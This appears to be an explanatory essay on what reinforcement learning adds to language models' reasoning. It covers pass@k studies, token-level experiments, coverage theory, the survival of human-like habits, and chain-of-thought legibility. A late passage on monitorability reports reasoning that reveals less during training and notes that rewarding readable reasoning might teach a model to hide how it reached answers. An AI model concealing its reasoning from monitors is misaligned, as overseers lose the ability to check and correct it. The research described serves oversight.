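A mathematical problem has no opponent, so AlphaProof could not use self-play to get tasks that matched its ability. It needed a very large supply of problems, and people had written far too few in Lean, so Google DeepMind trained a language model to translate problems from ordinary mathematical language into Lean. The model turned about a million problems into some 80 million formal statements. Many of the translations were inaccurate, but they were still precise statements that AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove. For especially hard problems, the system also generated many variations of each one and trained on those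 before returning to the original problem.

At the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2024, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems that weren't about geometry, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system that solved the geometry problem, it scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. People had translated the problems into Lean. Some solutions took up to three days, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

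## How much of a reasoning model's skill was already in the base model

R1-Zero solved far more competition problems after reinforcement learning than before it. Its base model may have been unable to solve the additional problems, or it may have solved them only occasionally. Single-attempt scores can't distinguish these explanations, because a model that finds the right method one time in ten also fails most single attempts. Researchers therefore give the base model many attempts at each problem and check whether it solves as many problems as the trained model.

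### The pass@k test

The test compares pass@k (the share of problems solved at least once in k tries) before and after reinforcement learning, for k from one to hundreds. If the base model catches up when both get many tries, reinforcement learning made the model more likely to produce solutions the base model could already write. If the trained model stays ahead even then, the training added skill the base model lacked.

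Drawing exactly k answers to each problem gives a noisy estimate. Researchers instead draw a larger number n, count the correct answers c, and average this quantity over the problems:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n, so the fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct answer. If 1 of 16 answers is correct, half of all groups of eight contain it, and the estimate of pass@8 is 50%. The estimator is unbiased, meaning right on average, because every group of k answers is itself a fair sample. Using the observed success rate of 1/16 as p in 1 − (1 − p)^k gives about 40%, and this shortcut is too low on average.

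Reinforcement learning can raise a model's success rate on a single try while lowering its chance of solving a problem at least once in many tries. Suppose a test has an easy problem, which the base model solves in 10% of attempts, and a hard one, which it solves in 2%. After reinforcement learning, the model solves the easy problem 90% of the time and the hard one never. Pass@1, the average success rate on a single try, has risen from 6% to 45%. With 16 tries per problem, the base model's average is 55% and the trained model's is 50%. With 256 tries, the base model solves both problems almost every time.

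### Where the test can mislead

When a model gets many tries at a problem, lucky guesses count as solutions. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would solve 0.1% of them in one try, but 23% in 256 tries and 64% in 1,024. Real models don't guess evenly, but a model whose guesses vary more will hit the right answer by accident more often, which favours the base model because its answers usually vary more. Programming problems are a better test, since a wrong program seldom passes a full set of checks.

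Failing to solve a problem in many attempts doesn't show that a model can't solve it. A model that solves a problem in 0.1% of attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row.

A language model gives almost every possible text some probability, however small. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, concede that with an astronomically large number of attempts, even random tokens would eventually spell out a correct solution. If training raises the probability of a proof from one in a trillion to one in ten, a strict reader could still say that the model only became more likely to write something it could already write. But in practice, nobody could have got that proof out of the base model.

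The sampling settings also matter. Many of these studies use a temperature of 0.6 and, at each step, drop the least likely tokens, which together make up the last 5% of the probability. The model then cannot produce a solution that needs one of the dropped tokens, however many answers the researchers draw. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) recommends caution with pass@k for this reason.

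### Evidence that reinforcement learning mostly selects

Yue and colleagues compared base models with their RL-trained versions in mathematics, programming and questions about images. For mathematics they used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The RL versions were trained with GRPO on grade-school and competition problems. These versions did better with one try per problem, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark when both had tens or hundreds of tries. On the Minerva benchmark, the largest base model led by about 9 points with 128 tries. In a separate training run, the share of training problems solved in one try rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 tries fell.

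To check for lucky guesses, the researchers read the solutions to the grade-school problems that each model solved least often. The base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 of these problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On the hardest AIME problems, the base model had one for 5 of 6 and the trained model for 4 of 6. Luck explains little of the grade-school result, but the AIME sample is too small to conclude much from. The programming results, where luck matters least, followed the same pattern.

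Their claim that the trained model's reasoning already exists in the base model rests partly on perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model:

perplexity = e^(−average of log p(token))

The trained model's answers had low perplexity under the base model, like the answers the base model tends to write, but this result comes from only two problems. Perplexity also averages over all the tokens in an answer, which hides the few that the base model would rarely choose. If a base model gives each token of a 1,000-token answer a probability of 90%, the perplexity is 1.11. Lowering ten of those probabilities to 1% raises the perplexity only to 1.16, but makes the answer more than 10^19 times less likely.

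The loss of coverage was hard to prevent. A KL penalty preserved unused skills in the StarCraft and Minecraft programs, but when Yue and colleagues added a small penalty, pass@1 stayed about the same and pass@128 was much lower than without it. Raising the temperature until the trained model's answers were as varied as the base model's helped only slightly. Learning from a stronger model did extend the range of problems a model could solve, unlike learning from its own answers. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written solutions scored above its base model at every k.

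In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) took 29 grade-school problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always chose its most likely token, but solved after reinforcement learning. They sampled the base model 64 times on each problem. It solved 23.5% of them with one try, 78% with eight and all 29 with 64. These were easy gains, since a model that succeeds in almost a quarter of its attempts already has most of the skill it needs. The result gives little evidence about problems the base model solves once in 10,000 attempts.

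In a related model, much of the apparent improvement was formatting. Du and colleagues scored answers both strictly, requiring the format used in training, and leniently, checking only the result. A short training run raised strict accuracy from 5% to 17.5% but changed lenient accuracy much less. Without changing the base model's weights, the researchers then raised its strict accuracy to 19.2% by strengthening a few directions in its internal activity that training had amplified. Most of these directions were connected with layout and the start of new steps. Another 2,000 training steps raised lenient accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, so longer training did improve the reasoning.

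#### Finishing, reliability and reach

A model can also gain by answering before it runs out of space. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, examined 20 released RL models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, each under several limits on the length of an answer. Let f be the share of answers a model finishes and a its accuracy on the finished ones, so that pass@1 is f · a. The change then splits exactly into two parts:

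change in pass@1 = (f after − f before) · a after + f before · (a after − a before)

Suppose a base model finishes 60% of its answers and gets half of those right, and the trained model finishes 90% and gets 55% of those right. Pass@1 rises by 19.5 points, of which 16.5 come from finishing and only 3 from reliability. Yang separately counted each model's score on problems that the other finished eight times and got wrong every time. The net reach is the trained model's score minus the base model's.

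With limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing within the limit accounted for 82% of the change in score. The base models often recovered when given more tokens. On the problems where the trained models had the clearest advantage at 4,000 tokens, the base models' score rose from 44% at that limit to 80% at 64,000 tokens, above the trained models' 68% at 4,000. Sixteen of the 20 trained models had trained under limits that their base models seldom hit, and in all sixteen, part of the gain on physics problems came from higher reliability.

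Net reach was at most 2.1 percentage points on each of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Yang then checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved. The base model solved many of them when sampled more, and for others the answers differed only in how they were written. The trained model had really solved five that the base model kept getting wrong.

Yang's base models had already learned to write long reasoning, several of them by copying DeepSeek-R1. The small reach therefore shows that a further round of reinforcement learning added little to such models. It doesn't measure what R1-Zero gained over a model trained only to predict text.

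### Evidence that it can extend ability

Larger models may behave differently. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* reports that on AIME, a 7-billion-parameter base model caught up with its trained version, but at 32 billion parameters the trained version stayed ahead at every k tested. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because Yue and colleagues, using different training, had also seen a 32-billion-parameter base model overtake its trained version.

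#### Longer training and unfamiliar tasks

The best-known claim that reinforcement learning extends ability comes from ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning). *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) summarizes its result as progress on tasks where the base model did poorly, specifically two-dimensional puzzles made of letters. Yang tested ProRL v2, a later version trained for 3,000 steps on data that included some science. On physics problems under ProRL v2's own limit of 8,000 tokens, the whole gain came from finishing more answers within the limit.

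Two of the five real physics successes nevertheless came from ProRL v2. Yang's definition of reach also leaves out problems that the base model never got right but ran out of space on in some attempts. If these counted as unsolved, ProRL v2's reach would be 6.7 points, by far the highest of the models that Yang rechecked this way. Among the models with known training lengths, though, those trained for longer had only slightly more reach.

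Mathematics may be a poor place to look for new abilities, because base models are trained on so much of it. *RL Grokking Recipe* used synthetic programming puzzles called Manufactoria-HAS, with 742 for training and 100 for testing. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the test puzzles in 128 tries each, or 12,800 in total, which suggests an average success rate below about 0.02%. After reinforcement learning in several stages, it solved them all, a far larger change than any in the grade-school experiments. The stages matter on such a task because a model rewarded only for complete solutions learns nothing while every attempt fails.

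#### A curriculum at the edge of ability

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, aimed directly at problems that give no reward. They trained five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters in three rounds, each with the same steps:

1. The model made 256 attempts at each training problem, and the researchers sorted the problems by how many tries the first success took.
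2. A teacher wrote solutions to 20 problems, ten that the model could barely solve and ten just beyond it, and the model trained on them by imitation.
3. The model trained with GRPO on a range of problems chosen to include enough that it could sometimes solve.

Curriculum training raised average pass@256 on three mathematics tests by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. The curriculum-trained models solved 226 of the 538 problems that the base models had failed to solve in 256 tries. They also failed on 38 problems that the base models had solved, which gives a rough idea of how many results change through chance or forgetting.

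Reinforcement learning may not account for all of this gain, since each round also included imitation of a teacher. Part of the gain may also come from learning to finish answers or format them correctly. One of the five models had already learned from a version of DeepSeek-R1, yet before the curriculum it solved only 15% of the problems in MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition problems. Yang's five main base models, all smaller, got 85 to 91% of their finished answers right on the same test. The 15% score therefore suggests that many answers were cut off or in the wrong format. Ordinary RL also did better on one model, Qwen3-8B, than the average suggests, raising its pass@256 on AIME 2024 from 23.3% to 36.7%.

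#### Combining skills the model already has

A model can solve new problems without learning any new kind of step. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each right 70% of the time. It then completes the whole solution in 0.08% of attempts. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 95%, it succeeds in 36% of attempts. Before this modest improvement at each step, the model would almost always have failed to solve the problem in 64 attempts, but now it usually needs only two or three.

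Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested this by controlling which methods the model knew. They taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model an unfamiliar arithmetic in which symbols stood for numbers. Some problems asked for the result of a series of operations, and others gave the result and asked for the starting number. One group of models learned only to work forwards, another only to work backwards, and a third learned both but picked between them at random. All the examples had two to five operations, and reinforcement learning then used problems with six to nine.

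All three groups began with about 80% accuracy on the short problems. After reinforcement learning, the forward-only models levelled off at about 60% on the long problems and the backward-only models at about 50%. The models taught both methods reached at least 95%, mainly because they learned which method suited which problem. The models also got better at carrying out longer chains of operations, which the researchers count as improving a known strategy. None of the models taught only one method developed the other, even though it would have earned more reward.

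### Changing a few words in the answer

Scores alone don't show which of a model's choices produced its gain, so in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) altered the base model's answers while it was writing them. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, without a supervised stage, and tested both models on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. With one try per problem, the base model solved 10.0% and the trained model 19.3%.

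#### Making likely answers likelier

If reinforcement learning only concentrates a model on its most likely answers, the same effect should be possible without training. Power sampling tries this by drawing whole answers in proportion to p(y)^α, where p(y) is the base model's probability for answer y. With α = 4, as in this study, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. There are too many possible answers to list, so the method repeatedly rewrites parts of an answer and accepts or rejects each change by a rule that leads towards the desired probabilities.

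On MATH-500, power sampling recovered between 18% and 27% of the RL gain for three base models. On AIME it gave no consistent improvement. With power sampling, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 9.6% on the 2024 problems, compared with 10.0% for ordinary sampling, and 13.8% on the 2025 problems, about the same as always picking the most likely token. More answers ended in repetition, and the share with no final answer rose from 12% to 22%. A different setting or a longer limit might have worked better, but this result is evidence against the idea that the whole gain came from sharpening.

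#### Borrowing 4% of the tokens

The researchers then ran the base and trained models side by side on the same unfinished answer. The base model continued the answer as usual except where the two models' most likely next tokens differed. At those positions, about 4% of the total, the researchers used the trained model's choice.

| How the answer was written | Solved with one try | Solved within 16 tries |
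|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Base model, with "Wait" forced in by a fixed rule | 4.5% | 20.8% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% |
| The same, taking the base model's own top token where the models disagree | 14.7% | 36.7% |
| Base model, taking the trained model's top token where they disagree | 18.4% | 43.3% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 40.0% |

Borrowing these tokens recovered 90.5% of the gain (margin of error 77% to 109%). All the resulting answers began with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening. Forcing the base model to start with that word, without borrowing any later tokens, recovered 35%. The later borrowed tokens added another 5.2 points, more than half of the total gain. Using the base model's own top token at the same places added only 1.5 points, so the benefit came mostly from the trained model's choices and only a little from reduced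 randomness.

In 38 successful answers to problems that the base model had failed 16 times, three quarters of the later changes were ordinary choices of wording. Words such as "Wait", which people often take as a sign that a model is checking its work, made up about 2%. Adding "Wait" by a fixed rule made the base model worse, and adding it after an "Alright" opening lowered accuracy to 0.3%. The word seems to help when there is something to check, which a simple rule can't detect.

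#### Why few changes can carry a lot of learning

Most tokens in a solution follow almost automatically from the ones before, such as the rest of a long word or a number copied from the line above. Two models can agree on all of these and still differ in ability, so the 4% doesn't show that the base model already had 96% of the trained model's skill. Among AlphaGo's networks, too, those that matched human moves slightly more often played much better.

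Each borrowed token also becomes part of the text the base model continues. The altered answers averaged 6,217 tokens, close to the trained model's 6,504 and almost twice the base model's 3,248. At that length, 4% is about 250 tokens. If the base model had a 50% chance of making each of those choices on its own, it would make them all in about one in 10^75 answers. Many of the choices probably don't matter, but even if only 20 did, the base model would get them all right in only about one in a million answers.

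The method also needs the trained model at every position, to find where the two models disagree and to choose the token there. The small number of borrowed tokens therefore measures how often the models' first choices differ, and is little evidence of how much the trained model had to learn to make better choices.

The same experiment complicates the pass@k argument. With 256 tries, the base model solved 61.6% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%, which would usually be taken to mean that reinforcement learning had added nothing. But the mixture of the two solved 67.5%, while randomly picking one model to write each whole answer solved only 61.5%. The trained model had apparently learned choices that help on additional problems, but its answers had become too similar to one another for this to show in its own pass@256. The margin of error for the mixture's lead over the base model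 just includes zero, so that lead is less certain than its lead over the trained model.

#### Openings that set off reasoning

On easier problems, the first words of an answer can matter even more. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) searched for short openings that made a base model's sampled answers agree with one another, without using the correct answers. For Olmo-3-7B, the search found a period and a blank line followed by "Okay". This opening raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 42% to 78%, slightly above the RL-trained version's 75%. Starting with "Alright" and a comma raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 72% to 87%.

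Reinforcement learning raised the probability of these openings from 14% to 65% in Olmo and from 4% to 58% in Qwen. After the first two tokens, the base and trained models made similar predictions when they continued the same text, so much of the training in these runs went into learning how to begin a response. Zhang and colleagues may have measured a smaller effect because they used harder problems, different training or a limit of 8,192 tokens, when Wang and colleagues allowed almost four times as many.

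Wang and colleagues traced the effect of an answer's first word to the training data. "Okay" opened 83% of the machine-written reasoning examples in a late part of Olmo's pretraining. They replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token version of that data and trained the model on it. When its answers started with "Chicken", this model scored 37.2% on MATH-500, while a model trained on the unedited data scored 2.4% with the same opening.

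Olmo, the base model in this experiment, had learned to reason at length by imitating text written partly by other models. Finding a skill in such a base model therefore can't show how much of a reasoning model's skill came from text that people wrote.

### What it costs to find a rare solution

Whether a solution is new or merely rare matters less for training than how rare it is. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, made this precise with a coverage coefficient:

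coverage coefficient = largest value of π*(y|x) / π_base(y|x)

Here π* is the best policy under a reward with a KL penalty, π_base is the base model, and the maximum is over all questions x and answers y. The coefficient is roughly the number of samples needed from the base model to get a good answer. If the best policy almost always gives an answer that the base model writes once in a million attempts, the coefficient is about a million.

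For a simplified class of models, they proved that any algorithm that learns by sampling from the model needs, in the worst case, a number of samples at least proportional to

min(coverage coefficient, e^(R/β))

where R is the largest possible reward and β the weight of the KL penalty. The second quantity appears because the penalty limits how far the best policy can move from the base model. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, no answer can become more than about 22,000 times as likely as before. A strong penalty therefore makes the search cheaper by giving up on the rarest answers.

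Foster and colleagues distinguish how much sampling an algorithm needs from how much checking it needs. An algorithm that carefully chooses which answers to check can learn from few checked answers even when the base model has poor coverage, which helps a great deal when a person or a slow proof program does the checking. But the algorithm still has to sample to find answers worth checking, and no method can avoid this in general. They also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, whose number of samples grows at most polynomially with the coverage coefficient and the amount of checking.

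A search can need far fewer attempts if it can evaluate unfinished answers. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps and the base model generates the right one 10% of the time at each. Sampling whole proofs would succeed about once in 10^20 attempts. A search that could identify each correct step would need about ten tries per step, or 200 in all. Foster and colleagues proved a version of this result under extra assumptions about how well the algorithm can estimate the value of a partial answer. DeepSeek couldn't train an accurate enough value model for ordinary text, whereas AlphaProof could use Lean to reject invalid steps.

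The theory also fits the curriculum experiment. If just twenty teacher-written solutions raise the chance of success on similar problems from one in 100,000 to one in 100, reinforcement learning needs a thousandth as many samples to find a correct solution to reward.

### Results that no person had found

The problems in these experiments all had known answers, but in May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that was still open. This was Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. Nobody had found the answer in 80 years, so the model went beyond what people had achieved on the problem and could not have copied the answer from its training data.

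Pretraining may still have supplied most of what the proof needed. A base model trained on the mathematical literature might be reasonably likely to produce each necessary idea but almost never produce them all together. By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) notes that the example is extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to turn up by brute force. In terms of coverage theory, the model must have sampled from the right region far more often than blind search would, which it could have learned to do through imitation, reinforcement learning or both.

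To measure how much the base model and each later training stage contributed, a laboratory would have to repeat the search with the base model and then with the model after each stage, using the same tools and number of attempts. DeepMind did something similar for AlphaStar when it added the uses of human data one at a time. The comparison is harder for open problems, because one success isn't enough to estimate a success rate and each repetition may be very expensive. It would also need models whose training data ended before the solution was published, since a later model may have been trained on it.

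## Which human traits survive in the finished system

AlphaGo Zero was trained without human games, yet it plays many moves that a professional might have taught it. This makes it a useful control for programs trained on human records. If one of those programs shows a human trait, and a program trained without human records develops the same trait, the resemblance doesn't prove that the first program copied it, because the game itself may reward playing that way.

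Silver and colleagues tracked five joseki, standard corner sequences played by professionals, during AlphaGo Zero's three-day training run. All five appeared in its games against itself. After ten hours, the program favoured a corner sequence with a weak move. By 47 hours it most often played the 3-3 invasion, which is also common among professionals, and it later switched to a variation that professionals hadn't known.

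Some of the stages in between resembled those of a human learning Go. At three hours, the program mostly tried to capture stones, as beginners do. By 19 hours, its games showed the basics of territory, influence and keeping groups alive.

Ladders are among the first things human players learn, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in training. In a ladder, one player chases a group across the board with a long series of forced moves, and a single stone on the far side can decide the outcome. A person can learn the pattern from a teacher and trace it across the board, but the program had to discover it from games in which the result of a ladder lay dozens of moves ahead.

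Standard corner play is therefore weak evidence that a Go program learned from people. A trait found in human players but not in AlphaGo Zero is much stronger evidence.

### The range of strategies

Imitation gives a network some of every style in its training data, and reinforcement learning (RL) narrows that range, which is probably why AlphaGo's search did better with priors from the imitation policy. It is hard to say which styles RL removed from most language models, because nobody outside the company knows what the training data contained. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Echo Chamber* by training their own models from scratch, with 150 million or 1 billion parameters. The data included three collections of solved mathematics problems in recognizable formats, two in different styles of program code and one in ordinary prose. Other language models had written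 all the solutions, so the experiment shows what RL does to patterns from earlier training, whether or not they came from people.

The researchers then applied RL with grade-school problems. Within its first pass through the problems, a 150-million-parameter model trained on all three formats was writing almost everything in one of the code formats, and most of its gain in accuracy came during the same period. When the model answered each problem 64 times, its most common answer was right about 5% more often than before RL. But the share of problems with at least one right answer among the 64 fell towards the end of training.

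RL usually settled on the format in which the model was already most accurate, even if another was more common. One model initially wrote 62% of its solutions in one code format and 28% in the other, but ended up using the second.

The preferred format also depended on model size. Models with a billion parameters tended to settle on prose, even when a smaller model trained on the same data had settled on code. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the larger models were better at reaching correct answers in natural language, while the smaller ones relied on simpler, more predictable code. Humanlike writing can thus survive because the model is capable enough to reach correct answers with it.

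In this experiment, a KL penalty ten times as strong preserved some of the small model's variety. The model kept some of its prose solutions, solved about as many problems on the first try, and no longer got worse at solving problems within 64 tries. However, a KL penalty made pass@128 worse in Yue and colleagues' experiment.

### Habits of reasoning

Language models have no equivalent of AlphaGo Zero, because a model that learned nothing from human text, either directly or through other models, would have no human language to reason in. Researchers can instead add examples of a habit to the training data, or leave them out, and see what changes.

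In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) used the same RL method to train two base models of about the same size on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, the player can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started out poor at the game, but after 250 steps Qwen-2.5-3B solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama-3.2-3B solved 30%. Even before RL, Qwen often checked its results and backed out of failing attempts, while Llama rarely did either.

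To find out whether these habits caused the difference, the researchers had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Countdown solutions that showed particular habits. They trained Llama briefly on these examples and then applied RL. With examples that included backtracking, Llama improved about as much as Qwen. It did equally well when the examples showed the right habits but all reached wrong answers. Examples padded to the same length with meaningless tokens left Llama at 30 to 35%, so longer answers alone weren't the cause.

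When the examples taught the model four habits together, RL made checking and backtracking more common, but setting subgoals and working backwards from the target became rarer. Each of the two declining habits persisted, however, when the examples paired it only with backtracking. Whether a habit survived therefore depended on which other habits the model had available, as well as on how useful it was.

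Another experiment came closer to showing that models pick up these habits from people. Checking and backtracking were rare in a sample of 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical web text. Gandhi and colleagues selected documents that contained the habits, had a language model rewrite them as questions with worked reasoning, and trained Llama on 8.3 million tokens of the result. After RL, Llama again matched Qwen. A copy trained on documents with few of these habits improved only slightly.

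This shows that a model can acquire the habits by imitation, but not that they are distinctively human. Checking helps any solver that makes mistakes, and longer RL might have produced it in Llama without examples.

A model can also keep a human habit after it stops expressing it the way a person would. Partway through training, Qwen wrote comments such as that 8 × 35 is 280, which is too high. Later it left out such comments and tried one combination after another until one worked. The wording can even be arbitrary. Wang and colleagues edited a model's training data so that starting an answer with "Chicken" triggered its reasoning.

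### Readable reasoning

A reasoning model writes its working, often called a chain of thought, before it answers. This text starts out in human language because the base model learned to continue human text. But RL that rewards only the final answer does nothing to keep the text readable. R1-Zero's mixture of English and Chinese was an early sign that it can become less so.

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, put this argument in mathematical form. They define a model's language drift as

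average over questions x of KL(P(·|x), π(·|x))

where P is the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would write and π is the model's. They prove that supervised training on a fixed set of examples can't push drift beyond some finite limit, while RL that rewards only the answer has no such limit. They also prove that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach.

The last result is less worrying than it sounds, because drift is measured on the answers as well as the reasoning. Suppose people answer a question correctly 90% of the time and a model does so 99.9% of the time. Even if the model's reasoning is exactly what people would write, its drift is 0.37, rising to 1.06 if its error rate falls to one in a million. Sullivan and Koller reply that on tasks people usually get wrong, humanlike reasoning followed by correct answers would mean that the words had changed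 their meaning. But a model could also learn to reason like the few people who get the answer right, which would count as drift and still be readable.

#### Small models

Sullivan and Koller also trained three small base models on GSM8K, using RL in some runs and imitation of written solutions in others. To measure how legible the reasoning was, they cut it off at various points and showed each fragment, without the question, to three other small models. They treated reasoning as more legible when those models could more easily guess the answer that the trained model went on to give. In the last column below, a negative number means that reasoning was less legible after RL than after imitation.

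| Base model | Correct before training | Correct after RL | Correct after imitation | Difference in legibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 |

The "before" column counts correct answers that the untrained models followed with more text. Qwen could already solve most of the problems, and about two thirds of its improvement under RL came from learning to stop after answering. Llama and Gemma had to learn much more, and their reasoning became harder to follow. For both models, copies trained by RL with different random seeds were also worse at following one another's reasoning than copies trained by imitation, which suggests that each RL copy had changed in a different way.

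Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift is a side effect of learning new behaviour. Their experiment is only weak evidence for this, because Qwen was the only model that mostly became more reliable at skills it already had, and it differs from the other two in many ways. Weaker performance may explain some of the gap in readability, since bad reasoning is hard to follow even in plain English. It doesn't explain all of it, because the gap remained when they compared versions with similar accuracy.

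#### Large models

The evidence from larger models is more mixed, partly because technical faults can look like drift. Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, had a language model grade the reasoning of 14 models on hard science questions. Every reasoning model except Anthropic's Claude models sometimes wrote passages that were close to gibberish. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* reran the test of DeepSeek-R1 using a different company's servers:

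| R1's reasoning | Original test | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Scored 5 or higher | 34.9% | 0.5% |
| Scored 7 or higher | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |

The rerun gave better answers as well as clearer reasoning, so the first company had probably set up the model badly. Jose accepted that this had contaminated the results and that the paper's evidence didn't support some of its claims.

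When Alibaba's QwQ had to answer using only the reasoning it wrote before the text became illegible, it gave 36% more wrong answers. But this cutoff also removed any readable reasoning that came later. Across 100 attempts per question, QwQ's accuracy barely correlated with the readability of its reasoning, which is evidence against the idea that it had found a more efficient private language.

OpenAI's o3 is a stronger case, with phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" in its reasoning. In the discussion of *The unintelligibility is ours*, an essay on this kind of text, one participant cites a finding that o3 used the word "overshadow" up to 60,000 times as often as it appears in ordinary web text. Another, who had helped analyse o3's reasoning, reports that the repeated nonsense came mostly from later safety training, which acted on the reasoning directly. During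 the earlier RL for capabilities, the model had already begun to use new terms and give old words new meanings.

Newer models from the same company don't show a steady trend. Characters from non-Latin scripts made up 0.016% of the tokens in GPT-5's reasoning and 0.012% in a version of GPT-5.2, but 0.55% in GPT-5.3-Codex. Participants point out that several models from other companies are more capable than o3 and write much more normal English, so high skill doesn't require strange language.

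It is hard to tell whether those models stayed readable without being trained to, because companies seldom reveal whether they train the reasoning to look clear. According to one participant, Anthropic has said that it supervised its models' reasoning directly until recently, and that later models imitated reasoning from earlier ones before their own RL. This imitation can pass on readable English even if RL does nothing to maintain it. It can also pass on strange wording, and participants suggest that later OpenAI models may have picked up some of theirs from o3.

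Training settings also affect whether a model's reasoning stays readable. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* describes RL on mathematics problems, starting from models that had learned to imitate R1. Several settings, especially high sampling temperatures, produced accurate models whose reasoning contained nonsensical tokens.

#### Whether the reasoning still reveals what the model is doing

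Readable text is useful to an overseer only if it reflects how the model reached its answer. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, tests this partly by adding hints to questions. If a model picks an option 25% of the time without a hint and 85% of the time with a hint pointing to it, the hint accounts for at least 60 of those 85 percentage points. A second model that reads the reasoning should therefore report the hint's influence in at least 60/85, or 71%, of the cases where the answer matched the hint.

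OpenAI found most frontier reasoning models fairly easy to monitor by such tests, and longer reasoning generally made monitoring easier. It also found that the models did not become substantially harder to monitor, on average, during two large RL runs, for o3 and GPT-5.1. However, on some tasks that the models could do with little reasoning, their reasoning became shorter and revealed less during training.

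*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports a less favourable effect of length, with longer response limits during RL making models harder to monitor in most subjects. The difficulty of the training problems mattered even more. On mathematics, models scored 0.45 for monitorability after training on easy problems, 0.41 after medium ones and 0.06 after hard ones. This fits Sullivan and Koller's idea that reasoning changes most when a model has to learn something new.

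Developers could reward readable reasoning directly, but the model might then learn to write a plausible account that hides how it reached the answer. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), which proposes a measure of how much step-by-step computation a model can do without writing it down, suggests that slight pressure might be enough to keep reasoning readable if it drifts mostly at random. The paper leaves open whether applying such pressure is a good idea.

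### Weaknesses

KataGo's best-known weakness can't have come from human games, because KataGo learned by playing itself. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes a program trained solely to beat KataGo. The program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. In its most effective attack, it gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring and captures it, because KataGo evaluates the ring as safe until it can no longer be saved.

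The attacking program is otherwise so weak that human amateurs can beat it. Strong human players learned the attack and used it to beat KataGo without a computer's help. The same attack also worked against other superhuman Go programs.

Training KataGo against the attack didn't remove the underlying weakness. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences: training on handmade examples of the attack, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations of the same ring trick.

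There is much less evidence that human errors survive reinforcement learning. One possible but unconfirmed case is AlphaGo's loss to Lee Sedol after his move 78. The priors AlphaGo learned from human games may have led its search to neglect such a rare move.

*Echo Chamber* has a clearer example of RL strengthening a bad habit, although the habit came from machine-written text. Zhao and colleagues doubled the number of copies of one code collection in a small model's pretraining data. During RL, the model settled on that collection's format, even though its solutions in the other code format had been more accurate at the start. It ended up less accurate than a model pretrained on half as many copies. In most of their other runs, the model settled on the most accurate format.

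Language models may also share people's social biases. Two of OpenAI's monitoring tests examine whether a model's judgement of a personal dispute changes with the user's opinion, and whether its advice depends on the user's gender or other demographic traits. These tests measure whether the model's reasoning reveals such an influence, not where the influence came from. To show that a bias came from human text and survived RL, researchers would have to measure it in the base model and again after each training stage. They would also have to rule out training on human ratings as the source, since it can teach a model to agree with people.

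### What preserves a trait and what removes it

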